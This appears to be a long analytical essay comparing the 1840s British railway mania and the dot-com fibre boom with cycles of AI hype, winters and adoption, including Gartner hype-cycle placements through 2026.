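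Promoters had to tell Parliament how much a line would earn, and they hired "traffic takers" to estimate it. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the method. Observers at chosen points on the road counted stagecoaches day and night for two weeks, typically assuming ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach. The traffic takers doubled the number of passengers, assuming that more people would travel by rail, and multiplied by the distance and by a fare of about two old pence a mile (there were 240 to the pound). For freight, they counted only goods that already travelled a significant distance by road. They assumed that all this traffic would appear within a year or so of the line's opening and then stay permanently at that level.

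The promoters of the lines that Parliament authorised in 1845 forecast a total cost of £40.9 million, annual revenue of £4.67 million and annual profit of £2.85 million. Annual revenue would be 11.4% of the cost, and profit 7%. Odlyzko applies the 11.4% to the roughly 8,000 miles authorised from 1844 to 1846, at the promised cost of £20,000 a mile, which gives about £18 million a year. With the existing lines included, the industry's annual revenue should have reached £24–25 million by 1850 or 1851, up from £6.1 million in 1845.

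Many investors hoped for more than 7%. Several established lines were paying dividends of 10%, and shareholders had come to judge railways by that figure. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway suggested, as his personal opinion, that it might not be able to keep up its dividend, and its shares fell by about 5% within two days. By then investors could work out that at least £200 million would have gone into railways by 1850. To pay 10% on that sum, with running costs taking a third of revenue, the industry would have needed revenue of £30 million a year. The £400 million of construction that enthusiasts expected would have required £60 million a year, ten times what the railways were earning.

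### Share prices fell and building continued

Railway shares doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, according to the history website *Railway Mania*. Campbell and Turner's index peaked at 1,984 on 8 August 1845 and stayed near that level for two months. It had lost 18% by the end of November and reached its low of 673, 66% below the peak, on 19 April 1850. The index in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) fell by 64%. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that were originally priced at £50 and had once risen to £120. She wrote in 1849 that they were down to £20.

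Construction peaked two years after share prices did. Companies invested £13 million in 1845 and £44 million in 1847, which was about 7% of that year's GDP. From 1845 to 1850 they invested about £158 million. Odlyzko estimates that the whole boom, scaled to the modern US economy, would cost $4–5 trillion. Spending stayed high long after enthusiasm had gone because companies would rather finish a line for a small return than abandon it for none. New authorisations, which reflect fresh enthusiasm, fell to eight miles in 1850.

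The network grew every year, from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850 and 10,433 in 1860. Revenue also rose every year during the crash and reached £12.7 million in 1850. The damage was hardly visible in these totals, but it showed in revenue per mile, which fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to about £1,830 in 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856.

Odlyzko finds that the new lines also tended to cost 50–100% more than the promised £20,000 a mile, while many earned only £1,000–1,500 a mile a year instead of the promised £2,000. The East Anglian Railway was an extreme case. Its promoters forecast a cost of £8,786 a mile and annual revenue of £1,070 a mile, but it cost £18,342 a mile and was earning only £687 a mile as late as 1855.

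Lines that Parliament authorised later in the boom did worse. A shareholders' committee investigated Brontë's railway and calculated each part's return after interest on debt. Lines authorised before 1845 earned 7.65%, those from 1845 earned 4.15%, and those from 1846 earned 0.07%. The early promoters had taken the routes with the most traffic, and many of the later branches competed for the remaining traffic.

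### Why the revenue came late

The traffic takers had a good record when the boom began, though they later failed. Odlyzko uses a comparison of six lines with the forecasts their promoters made in 1836. By 1843 the lines earned 80% of the forecast revenue, and he estimates that by 1845 they were within 5–10% of it. But construction had cost twice the estimate, so the return in 1843 was 4.5% instead of the forecast 10.3%.

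Part of this accuracy was luck. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway in early 1843, passengers were 50% more numerous than the forecast implied, but they paid 35% less per mile and their trips were 20% shorter. Passenger revenue was therefore about 79% of the forecast, and growth in traffic closed most of the gap within two years. Railway directors liked to quote the number of passengers, which had exceeded expectations. Investors concluded that the traffic takers had been too cautious and felt safe expecting more than the official estimates.

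In the 1840s the method failed for the country as a whole. Each set of promoters counted the coach passengers on its own route and doubled the total, and rival lines often counted the same passengers. Odlyzko shows how a sceptic could have caught this with published figures. Stagecoaches were taxed by capacity, and a government statistician had used the tax records to estimate 358 million passenger-miles of coach travel in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives £6 million a year. Freight revenue in 1845 was 56% of passenger revenue, which adds about £3 million. By the traffic takers' own rules, the entire network could therefore earn at most £9 million a year.

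Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million. The traffic takers' implied forecast of £24 million was too high by a factor of about 1.7, and the sceptic's ceiling of £9 million was too low by a factor of 1.6. Most of the ceiling's error was in freight, which earned £6.9 million. Neither calculation allowed for traffic growth after a line opened. Odlyzko treats the gap between the two figures as proof that investors should have known better, and it was certainly reason for doubt. But a sceptic who relied on the £9 million ceiling would also have been badly wrong about the industry's revenue.

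The railways first earned £24.4 million in 1859, when the network reached about 10,000 miles, roughly the size Parliament had authorised by 1846. Promoters in 1845 and 1846 had implied that this would take five or six years, but it took 13 or 14, a stretch factor of about 2.5. The economy had grown by about 40% in cash terms since 1845, so the forecast came true partly because of growth the forecasters had left out.

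This looks very much like Amara's law. The traffic takers forecast a constant figure of about £24 million, and the actual figure started below that and passed it in 1859. That was about 14 years after the forecasts, close to Ridley's 15, although a single case cannot confirm his rule. In 1857 the economist William Newmarch was already writing that even the traffic takers had failed to imagine such rapid progress. The forecasts were wrong because of an assumption about growth that anyone could have examined in 1845.

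One contemporary did get a date right. James Morrison, a Member of Parliament who wanted the state to take a share of railway profits, wrote in 1846 that in "some 20 or 30 years" those profits would be a large proportion of £28 million a year, and might exceed it. Earning £28 million would take £560 million of capital at the 5% return he assumed. The industry reached that capital after 26 years and that profit after 29. Morrison understood that traffic would keep growing, and he thought the country could afford to invest only about £20–30 million a year. At that rate, £560 million would take 20 years or so to spend. Odlyzko admits that guesswork played a part. He also found this forecast by searching through the writing of the period, and anyone who reads enough old forecasts will find one that came true.

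None of these figures shows when railways changed national output. Railway revenue was equivalent to 1.1% of GDP in 1845 and 3.5% in 1860, but that leaves out what customers gained from cheaper transport. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated in 1970 that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost England and Wales around a tenth of national income. His estimate depends on how well canals and coaches could have replaced railways, and it measures how much the country relied on them in 1865, not how much they had added to growth. Nicholas Crafts later estimated that steam power as a whole, including railways, made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after 1850. A large economic effect therefore came after the crash, while shareholders were still waiting for a decent return.

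### Internet traffic and the fibre build-out

Exaggerated traffic claims also circulated during the American dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Executives at WorldCom, a telecoms company that owned the internet carrier UUNET, told audiences for years that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is about 12.5-fold growth in a year. Odlyzko, who was then at the telephone company AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that American internet backbones, the long-distance links between networks, carried 16 terabytes in December 1994, about 1,500 in December 1996 and 20,000–35,000 in December 2000. Traffic had doubled every three or four months during 1995 and 1996, but only about once a year from 1997 to 2000.

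The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had been true for about two years, and executives kept repeating it afterwards. If traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month, more than 1,000 times the measured level. Shared among 500 million users, a generous number for the time, that is about 230 kilobits a second each, day and night. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, made a similar calculation and noted that most people were still using 28-kilobit modems for about an hour a day.

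The US government retired its internet backbone in 1995, and the private carriers that replaced it would not release their traffic figures. CAIDA estimates that true growth rates took five years to emerge. Unlike a sceptic in 1845, who had coach taxes to work with, an outsider in 1998 had to estimate traffic from fragmentary data, though anyone could still have done the arithmetic about modems.

Carriers spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-haul fibre-optic networks in the United States, according to Odlyzko. European mobile operators spent a similar amount on licences for third-generation phone networks. He estimates that, relative to the economy, the railway mania was more than ten times as large as either. Much of the fibre stayed "dark", meaning no equipment was sending light through it. Estimates from the early 2000s commonly put the share in use below 10%. This low share overstates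 the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and extra strands cost little. Better equipment also let each strand carry far more data, which delayed the need for the dark ones.

The Nasdaq Composite, the US share index most associated with technology companies, rose from about 1,000 in mid-1995 to 5,049 in March 2000. It then fell 78%, to 1,114, by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Internet traffic kept growing throughout. In a 2010 discussion titled *off-topic* on a network engineers' mailing list, one engineer recalled that the large carriers he had seen had doubled their traffic every 9 to 14 months since the mid-1990s. This is one person's memory, though it fits Coffman and Odlyzko's measurements. At that pace, traffic would have grown at least 380-fold in the ten years after the crash began, while the Nasdaq was still at about half its peak.

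An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens every forecast wait by the same factor. If traffic doubles every 365 days instead of every 100, each level of traffic takes 3.65 times as long to reach as forecast, so a thousandfold increase takes ten years instead of less than three. The traffic that the claim implied for December 2000 would have arrived in about 2011, or between 2007 and 2013 at the engineer's range of speeds. Adding three years to every forecast date would have made the dates too late for the first doublings, about right for the fourth and far too early for the later ones.

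According to *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, futurologists in the 1990s predicted that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years. The US Census Bureau estimates that online sales were about 1% of American retail sales in late 2000 and about 16% in 2025. That is a huge business but still far short of the prediction. The crash caused 135 large dot-com companies to fail. Some survivors, such as Amazon, lost more than 90% of their share value and later became some of the world's most valuable companies.

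### Krugman's forecast

One well-known wrong forecast about the internet came from a sceptic. Krugman (1998) predicted in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, an article for the technology magazine Red Herring, that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

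Krugman based his argument on a reference class, the 100 "very likely" innovations in Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000*. By his count about a third had happened, and all the errors were overestimates of progress. He concluded that technology disappoints, but noted that the successes were mainly in information processing. The later expert panel that scored Kahn's list found the same exception. Krugman's base rate was right for new power sources and undersea cities, but he applied it to the internet, which belongs to the one field where it was wrong.

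In the same article, Krugman also predicted that productivity growth would drop in 1998, that inflation would probably exceed 3% in 1999, that the number of computing jobs would eventually fall, and that there would be a shortage of raw materials within 20 years. Econlib (2010) judges that most of these predictions failed, including the one about productivity, but that raw-material prices did rise. Econlib (2014) reports that Krugman later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the productivity boom. He told Snopes that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

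BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* defends the economic half of the forecast but gives the half about people having nothing to say "a total zero". The economic defence has some merit, because American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s but slowed again after about 2004, when far more people were going online. Someone who looked only at the productivity figures could have doubted the internet's effect for years after 2005. The comparison with the fax machine is still hard to defend, since industries including music, advertising and retail reorganised around the internet. Krugman did not name a measure, so the question can't be settled.

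His case also shows that share prices can be a misleading test of a forecast. In 2002, with the Nasdaq down by more than three-quarters and carriers going bankrupt, he would have looked right. But traffic had kept doubling, so his prediction about growth was already wrong.

### The two booms compared

| Measure | British railways, 1840s | American dot-com boom |
|---|---|---|
| What promoters promised | £24–25 million of revenue by 1850–51; many investors expected 10% dividends | Traffic doubling every 100 days; all shopping online within a couple of years |
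| Investment | About £158 million in 1845–50; 7% of GDP in the peak year | About $100 billion on long-haul fibre alone |
| Rise in share prices | Doubled in about two years | Fivefold in under five years |
| Fall in share prices | 64–66% in about four and a half years | 78% in about two and a half years |
| What companies built | Network grew from 2,441 miles (1845) to 6,621 (1850) | National fibre networks, mostly dark at first |
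| Growth during the crash | Revenue rose every year and doubled by 1850 | Traffic roughly doubled every year |
| When usage met the forecast | 1859, eight or nine years late | About 2011 for the traffic implied for 2000, roughly 11 years late |
| When the boldest promise came true | Not by 1875, when the return was under 5% | Not by 2025, when about 16% of retail sales were online |

Technical progress is harder to compare than traffic or revenue. Railway statistics include no single measure of a locomotive's quality, so mileage and traffic have to stand in for it. These measure how far the technology had spread, and neither crash stopped that growth. But new railway projects almost stopped, and annual investment in the 1850s was about a quarter of its 1847 peak, so the railway crash probably slowed later construction even though the network kept growing.

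### Did the technology win in the end?

People who cite these cases usually mean that the promoters were right but early. That is fair for the basic technology. Trains were faster and cheaper than coaches, and the internet connected almost everyone in rich countries. One writer in the 1840s expected travel by horse and on foot to become nearly extinct, which sounded ridiculous until the car arrived. But the investors who had paid for railway track gained nothing from the car.

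Railway promoters underestimated how many people would travel but overestimated how far they would go and how much they would pay. WorldCom's executives correctly predicted that internet traffic would grow enormously, but were wrong about how fast. In both industries, popularity was a poor predictor of income because a service can attract customers by being cheap.

Of the errors that time could correct, the largest was about timing. Many people in the 1840s expected at least 20,000 miles of railway within a few years. One writer, more patient than most, thought that converting most of Britain's main roads to railways was work for "this generation, or the next". Britain and Ireland had almost 24,000 miles by 1920, about 75 years later. That writer's vision had roughly come true, but anyone who bought shares in 1845 because of it had probably died by then.

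Investors had been wrong about who would profit from the railways, and waiting did not change that. Railway shares never fell below their 1849–50 lows again in the nineteenth century, but the industry's return on capital was only about 4.5–4.7% in the early 1870s. Passengers, manufacturers and landowners near the lines gained a great deal. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country mechanically and "great failures" commercially. Both judgements were correct, because the technology succeeded without giving its investors the profits they had expected.

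Odlyzko describes most of the railway investors as new to share markets. But Campbell and Turner studied the lists of people who subscribed to new lines and found that merchants contributed 31% of the capital, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, contributed only 1.2%. Their source for the peak of the boom lists only people who subscribed £2,000 or more and doesn't record who bought the shares afterwards, so it probably misses many small investors. It is still good evidence that experienced people with a lot of money at stake believed the forecasts. The merchants' mistake in 1845 is a reason for forecasters to be cautious about treating the confidence of wealthy, well-informed investors as evidence that transformative AI will arrive early.

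### What a boom could tell a forecaster about dates

In the autumn of 1845, the obvious precedent for the frenzy of investment in railways was the boom of the 1830s. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls that boom a "giant, wildly speculative, and successful" mania, because investors who held on did well, though only after a crash and several gloomy years before the lines began to pay. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch had warned since 1832 that railway shareholders would do badly, and much the same argument was wrong about the 1830s boom but right about the 1840s one. Another boom in the 1860s added about as many miles as that of the 1840s, according to Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*. Since one technology had three booms in 30 years, a boom cannot mark a fixed distance from maturity.

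The promoters' earlier forecasts were more useful. Someone who had compared the 1836 estimates with the results could have expected the new lines to cost twice as much as promised and to reach their forecast revenue several years after opening. The doubled cost alone would have halved the promised 7% return. Few people made this comparison. A lawyer's 1847 book did, but with misleading statistics. Parliament made traffic estimates optional in 1846 because hearings about them took too long.

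A boom can also change the date by paying for construction. How much the railway mania did so depends on what would have happened without it. In 1845 the more cautious critics thought that Britain could afford about £20 million of railway investment a year. If companies had invested that amount each year from 1846, their total investment would have been £57 million below the actual figure at the end of 1850, level with it by 1856, and £40 million above it by 1860. On this comparison the mania brought construction forward by a few years, and the slump then cancelled the gain. But there is no reason to think that investors would have put in £20 million a year without the excitement. They had invested only £5 million in 1844, and at that rate the network would have taken decades longer to build.

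According to one theory, a crash is a sign that large-scale adoption of a new technology is becoming likely. As the technology spreads, its risks become risks to the whole economy, so investors demand a higher return for holding any shares and prices fall. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested this theory on daily railway share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it. The website *Railway Mania* gives a simpler account, in which investors assumed that recent profits would continue, companies built too much, and the economy turned down. If so, forecasters could have learned about railway profits from the crash, but hardly anything about when people would use railways.

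A forecaster in 1999 was in much the same position. The boom was no guide to whether traffic was doubling every 100 days or every year, because investors believed the faster figure either way. A forecaster could find the true rate by measuring traffic, and then use it to estimate dates. Doubling every year meant a thousandfold increase by about 2009, whatever happened to the Nasdaq. Online shopping had no comparable trend to extend, because sales had only just become large enough to count. A forecaster would have had to guess how quickly people would change their habits and shops would build warehouses.

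In both cases, inventors had done the hardest technical work before the boom. Trains were carrying passengers in 1830 and computers were exchanging data long before 1995, so the delays of eight years, eleven years or several decades came from construction, demand and habit. These delays can reasonably inform forecasts of how quickly firms will adopt AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how long it takes to build a machine that nobody has yet built, which was the task in most of AI's own booms.

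## Hype and disappointment in AI, from the 1960s to 2026

### Promises with dates

AI's early promoters gave dates for what future machines would achieve. In a November 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In October 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1930s. The program did not discover the theorem, because a mathematician had already proposed it. Both achievements came about 39 years after Simon's prediction.

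Machine translation had an even earlier boom. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the project, thought machine translation might be achieved in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the American agencies that funded the research concluded that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much. The agencies then cut nearly all of that funding. Google launched a free translation service in 2006, and it became good enough for much everyday use after Google switched it to neural networks in 2016.

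In a 1965 book, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to the modern definition of AGI, or beyond it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation.

### The Lighthill report and the first winter

Researchers call a period in which funding and interest collapse an "AI winter". The best-known cause of the first one in Britain is a 1973 report by James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, had commissioned it. Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If there are ten options at each step, a program that solves problems by trying sequences of steps has 100,000 sequences to consider for five steps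 and a million billion for 15. Methods that impressed people on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. Lighthill saw a future for industrial automation and for computer models of the brain, but very little for the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. The government then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities.

Lighthill was right about the methods of 1973. In some fields, programs later avoided the combinatorial explosion by learning which options were worth trying. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player this way in 2016.

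In 1969 the US Congress told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military use, and DARPA, the department's research agency, cut back AI funding in the mid-1970s. One of the programmes it ended, on speech understanding, had met its target. In 1971 DARPA had asked for a system that could, within five years, understand connected speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words with under 10% error. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in 1976 with 1,011 words and about 5% error. But Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted a restrictive grammar, and DARPA declined to fund the researchers' proposed five-year follow-up programme.

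### Expert systems

The AI boom of the 1980s had real customers, who bought expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The most famous, XCON, checked and completed customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, which estimated that XCON was saving the company up to $40 million a year by 1986. By the usual textbook account, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars of sales in 1980 to billions in 1988. Governments also invested. Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a budget of several hundred million dollars, to build computers that could converse, translate and reason.

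The decline began in 1987, when the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed because ordinary workstations had become as fast and much cheaper. The programs also disappointed their owners. XCON needed more rules for each new product and accumulated many thousands, and such systems failed abruptly on cases their rules did not cover. DARPA cut its AI spending again. The Japanese project ended its main programme in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised.

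| Forecast | Due | When it happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: useful machine translation | 1959 at the latest | 2006 to 2016, depending on the standard | 10 to 12 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996, in part | 3.9 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet | Over 3 |
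| John McCarthy, 1968: a bet that a computer would beat the Scottish chess champion David Levy | 1978 | 1989 | 2.1 |
| DARPA, 1971: speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary | 1976 | 1976 | 1 |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982: computers that translate and converse | 1992 | About 2016 to 2022 | 3.4 to 4 |

People remember most of these forecasts because they failed, so the table exaggerates how late AI usually is. Still, the forecasts that slipped least were narrow. DARPA set a numerical target, and the chess forecast was about beating one player, Levy, whose rating was known. Simon's 1965 forecast, the vaguest, remains unmet after 61 years.

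### One peak or several

Gartner's curve has one peak, but AI has had at least three, in the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2020s, and arguably another after 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* cites this history to dispute the view that the present anxiety is a stage on the way to success, since earlier versions of AI went through enthusiasm and despair without reaching widespread adoption.

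Giving each AI technology its own hype curve works for expert systems but not for neural networks. Expert systems had a single peak and then sank, apart from the business-rules software that descends from them. A defender of the curve can say that large language models began a new one, but neural networks are one technology by any reasonable standard. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a simple neural network, to reporters who wrote that it would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Interest collapsed around 1969, revived in 1986 with a better training method, faded in the 1990s and returned in 2012. Someone who fitted the curve to neural networks in 1990 would have placed them on the slope of enlightenment, shortly before they went out of fashion for more than a decade.

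Capability didn't follow these swings closely. Chess is a convenient check because programs play rated games. MacHack, an MIT program, was rated roughly 1,400 to 1,500 in 1967, about the level of an average club player. Belle, from Bell Labs, reached about 2,250 in 1983 and was the first program to earn the title of master. The average gain was about 50 points a year over a period that included the first winter. The best human players were rated about 2,800, so someone extending that trend in 1983 would have expected a computer champion in about 1994, which was three years too early, compared with 30 years for Simon's prediction. Progress in chess came largely from faster computers, which other industries were paying for. A field without such a subsidy might have suffered more from the cuts.

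### Self-driving cars

DARPA's 1980s programme included a self-driving land vehicle, which the agency abandoned. In the 2010s, executives and companies set dates for self-driving cars. In December 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York, with nobody touching the wheel, by the end of 2017. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner reported that his car had driven coast to coast, to South Carolina, without interventions while he supervised from the driver's seat. Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel for 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company developing the technology. John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected most Lyft rides to be in autonomous cars by 2021. General Motors planned a 2019 launch of driverless taxis. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers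 for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, stopped in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and lost its funding in 2024.

In March 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, ordered up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day, with delivery expected by about 2022. In February 2026 it reported over 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, or 6% of the capacity it had promised for about 2022.

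In 2017, amid these promises, Ridley wrote that he would "almost guarantee" a rash of reports in 2027 that reality had fallen short, with more jobs for drivers than ever. He guessed that in 2037 the pessimism would look foolish, because autonomous vehicles would suddenly be appearing everywhere.

He was right about the disappointment, and about jobs. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.75 million in 2017 to 2.07 million in 2024. But the worst of the disappointment came in 2022 and 2023, when Ford gave up on fully self-driving cars and Cruise stopped its robotaxi service. Waymo's weekly rides then rose from about 10,000 in the summer of 2023 to 200,000 in February 2025, and doubled in the following year. The recovery had therefore begun before he expected the disappointment.

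It is too early to judge his second date. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides are about 0.15% of the roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week that Uber handled worldwide in late 2025. If Waymo's rides kept doubling every year, they would reach 100 million a week in early 2034, which most people would call "everywhere". Eight doublings in a row would be hard for a business that needs cars, depots and permission from each city, and growth has already slowed from its 2024 pace. Even so, 2037 looks reasonable, and better than any date the industry was offering in 2017.

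### Where Gartner has put AI since 2022

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have announced the end of the AI boom many times, often citing Gartner. *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, a review by the software company Pragmatic Coders, reports that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots, were near the peak of Gartner's hype cycle in 2022. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, went straight to the peak in 2023.

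In August 2024 Gartner forecast that companies would drop at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial by the end of 2025, because of poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear value (Campus Technology, *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects*, 2024). In a survey that S&P Global published in 2025, the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI trials before they went into use, which supports the forecast.

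Generative AI reached the trough in the 2025 edition. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) gives reasons that have more to do with customers than with the models. The average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the return, and only 43% of organisations had data that was fit to use. Gartner (2025) reports two new arrivals at the peak, "AI-ready data" and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

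That November, Gartner's *3Q25 High Tech Roundup* (2025) described AI as sinking faster into the trough. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that AI would stay there all year, and that firms would therefore mostly buy it as a feature from their existing software suppliers instead of starting ambitious projects of their own.

The placements in 2026 are hard to reconcile. Gartner still had generative AI in the trough in September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. But Hwang, a reporter at the South Korean outlet Digital Today, describes a Gartner chart from May on which generative AI applications such as coding assistants and summarisers were already climbing the slope. None of the 30 technologies on that chart had reached the plateau. In July Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) called large language models the most mature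 of them and expected chatbots and applications to reach the plateau soon. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agents at the peak. A September chart for Japan alone also puts agents there, along with "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models (ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期* (2026)).

| Edition | Technology | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Pragmatic Coders) | Foundation models | Near the peak |
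| 2023 (Pragmatic Coders) | Generative AI | Peak |
| 2025 (BigDATAwire) | Generative AI | Trough |
| 2025 (Gartner) | AI agents | Peak |
| May 2026 (Hwang) | Generative AI applications | Slope |
| 2026 (Gartner) | Agentic AI | Peak |
| September 2026 (TechCentral.ie) | Generative AI | Trough |
| September 2026, Japan only (ITmedia) | Frontier AI | Peak |

A coding agent runs on a frontier language model and is also a generative AI application, so in 2026 one could cite Gartner to place it at the peak, in the trough or on the slope of the hype cycle.

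The positions also conflict with Gartner's own rules of thumb. Its 2003 guide put adoption under 5% in the trough and at about 30% at the plateau. Hwang reports that more than half of the target market had adopted the applications on the slope in May 2026. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst responsible for its spending forecasts, told clients in October 2025 that generative AI features were "now ubiquitous" in the software that firms already used, and in the same sentence that the technology would be in the trough in 2026 (Gartner, 2025). Evidently the trough now refers to mood, or to whether buyers think they are getting their money's worth.

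Gartner has given nearly the same estimate for AGI each time. Fudzilla (2024) reports, with some mockery, that the 2024 chart of emerging technologies put it at least ten years away, if it ever comes. Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* reports that the 2025 AI chart defined AGI as the ability to match or surpass people across all cognitive tasks, put it more than ten years away and rated its maturity "embryonic". Gartner's public summary of the 2026 edition, which came out on 1 October, gives no date for AGI, and only clients can see the full chart.

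Like the chart's other year ranges, this label refers to when mainstream firms will adopt the technology, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Hassabis's estimate of two to three years for building such a system. "More than ten years" is also Gartner's longest category, so it could mean 11 years or 100.

### What happened after the calls

The best-known claim that AI hype was fading appeared in The Economist in August 2024. Shares in the Western companies leading the AI boom had fallen 10% in a month. According to the Census Bureau, only about 5% of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier in the year, and roughly the same share planned to use it in the following months. The magazine said that AI companies still had to prove their worth to the real economy and that the hype cycle did not guarantee they would, but it did not predict that they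 would fail.

The fall in share prices was brief, and the Nasdaq passed its July 2024 peak that November.

Adoption also rose, but a change in the Census Bureau's survey question makes it easy to exaggerate the increase. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that did was close to 10% by that autumn. It then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounts, and the share jumped to about 18%. By August 2026 it was about 22%. The rise from 5% to 22% suggests that use more than quadrupled in two years. If the new question raises the answer by a constant factor of 1.8, then 22% corresponds to about 12% on the old one, and use rose about 2.4-fold. That is still a large increase for a period in which, according to Gartner, generative AI fell into the trough and stayed there.

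Use of agents is at an earlier stage. Only 17% of organisations had deployed them, according to a survey that Gartner (2026) cites. Gartner's Chinese edition adds that another 42% expected to deploy agents within 12 months and 22% in the year after. If all of them did, 81% would have agents in about two years. Gartner also expects firms to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Adoption could still reach 81%, because a firm may cancel some projects and keep others.

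AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the number of firms using AI. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $3.4 billion in mid-2024, and it was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. An annualised figure is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. These figures are unaudited, come from companies or leaks, and are a good guide to a year's revenue only if customers stay. If a customer doubles its spending in December to try a new product and halves it in January, the December figure counts the extra spending as if it lasted all year. Such distortions are too small to explain most of the growth, but they could account for a difference of 10 or 20% between two companies.

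Gartner also raised its own forecasts. In January it expected worldwide AI spending to grow by 44% in 2026, in May by 47% (Gartner, 2026), and in September by 49.5%, to about $2.7 trillion. More than 45% of the money goes on infrastructure such as servers and chips, which suppliers buy in anticipation of demand. Much of the total therefore reflects what AI companies expect and is little evidence of whether customers are benefiting. Spending on generative models is a closer measure of use, and in September Gartner raised its growth forecast for that spending from 110% to 117%.

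Measured capability rose quickly through both calls. When OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, its best model fixed 33% of the software faults, and by the end of 2025 the best model fixed 80.9%. The true gain is likely to be smaller, because the faults came from public code and some models' training data probably included the answers. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the best score rose from 12% in the spring of 2024 to 72.6%, about the same as people scored. METR's later assessment of Anthropic puts the start of a further acceleration in October 2025, within weeks of Gartner's remark that AI was sinking faster into the trough.

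| Measure | Around August 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices of leading AI firms | Down 10% in a month | Nasdaq at a new high by November 2024 |
| American firms using AI, old question | About 5% | Close to 10%, autumn 2025 |
| American firms using AI, new question | Not asked | About 18%, late 2025; about 22%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, unaudited | $3.4 billion | About $20 billion, end of 2025 |
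| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 33% | 80.9%, end of 2025 |

The pessimists' best evidence concerns profits. In the summer of 2025 a report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI, and the press repeated the number widely. The figure deserves little weight, because it rested on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public announcements, and a project counted as a success only if it had a marked effect on profit or productivity soon after its trial. In a separate survey, Gartner found that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or reorganised around it. About 11% of respondents did not know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025, which makes any profit from it hard to calculate.

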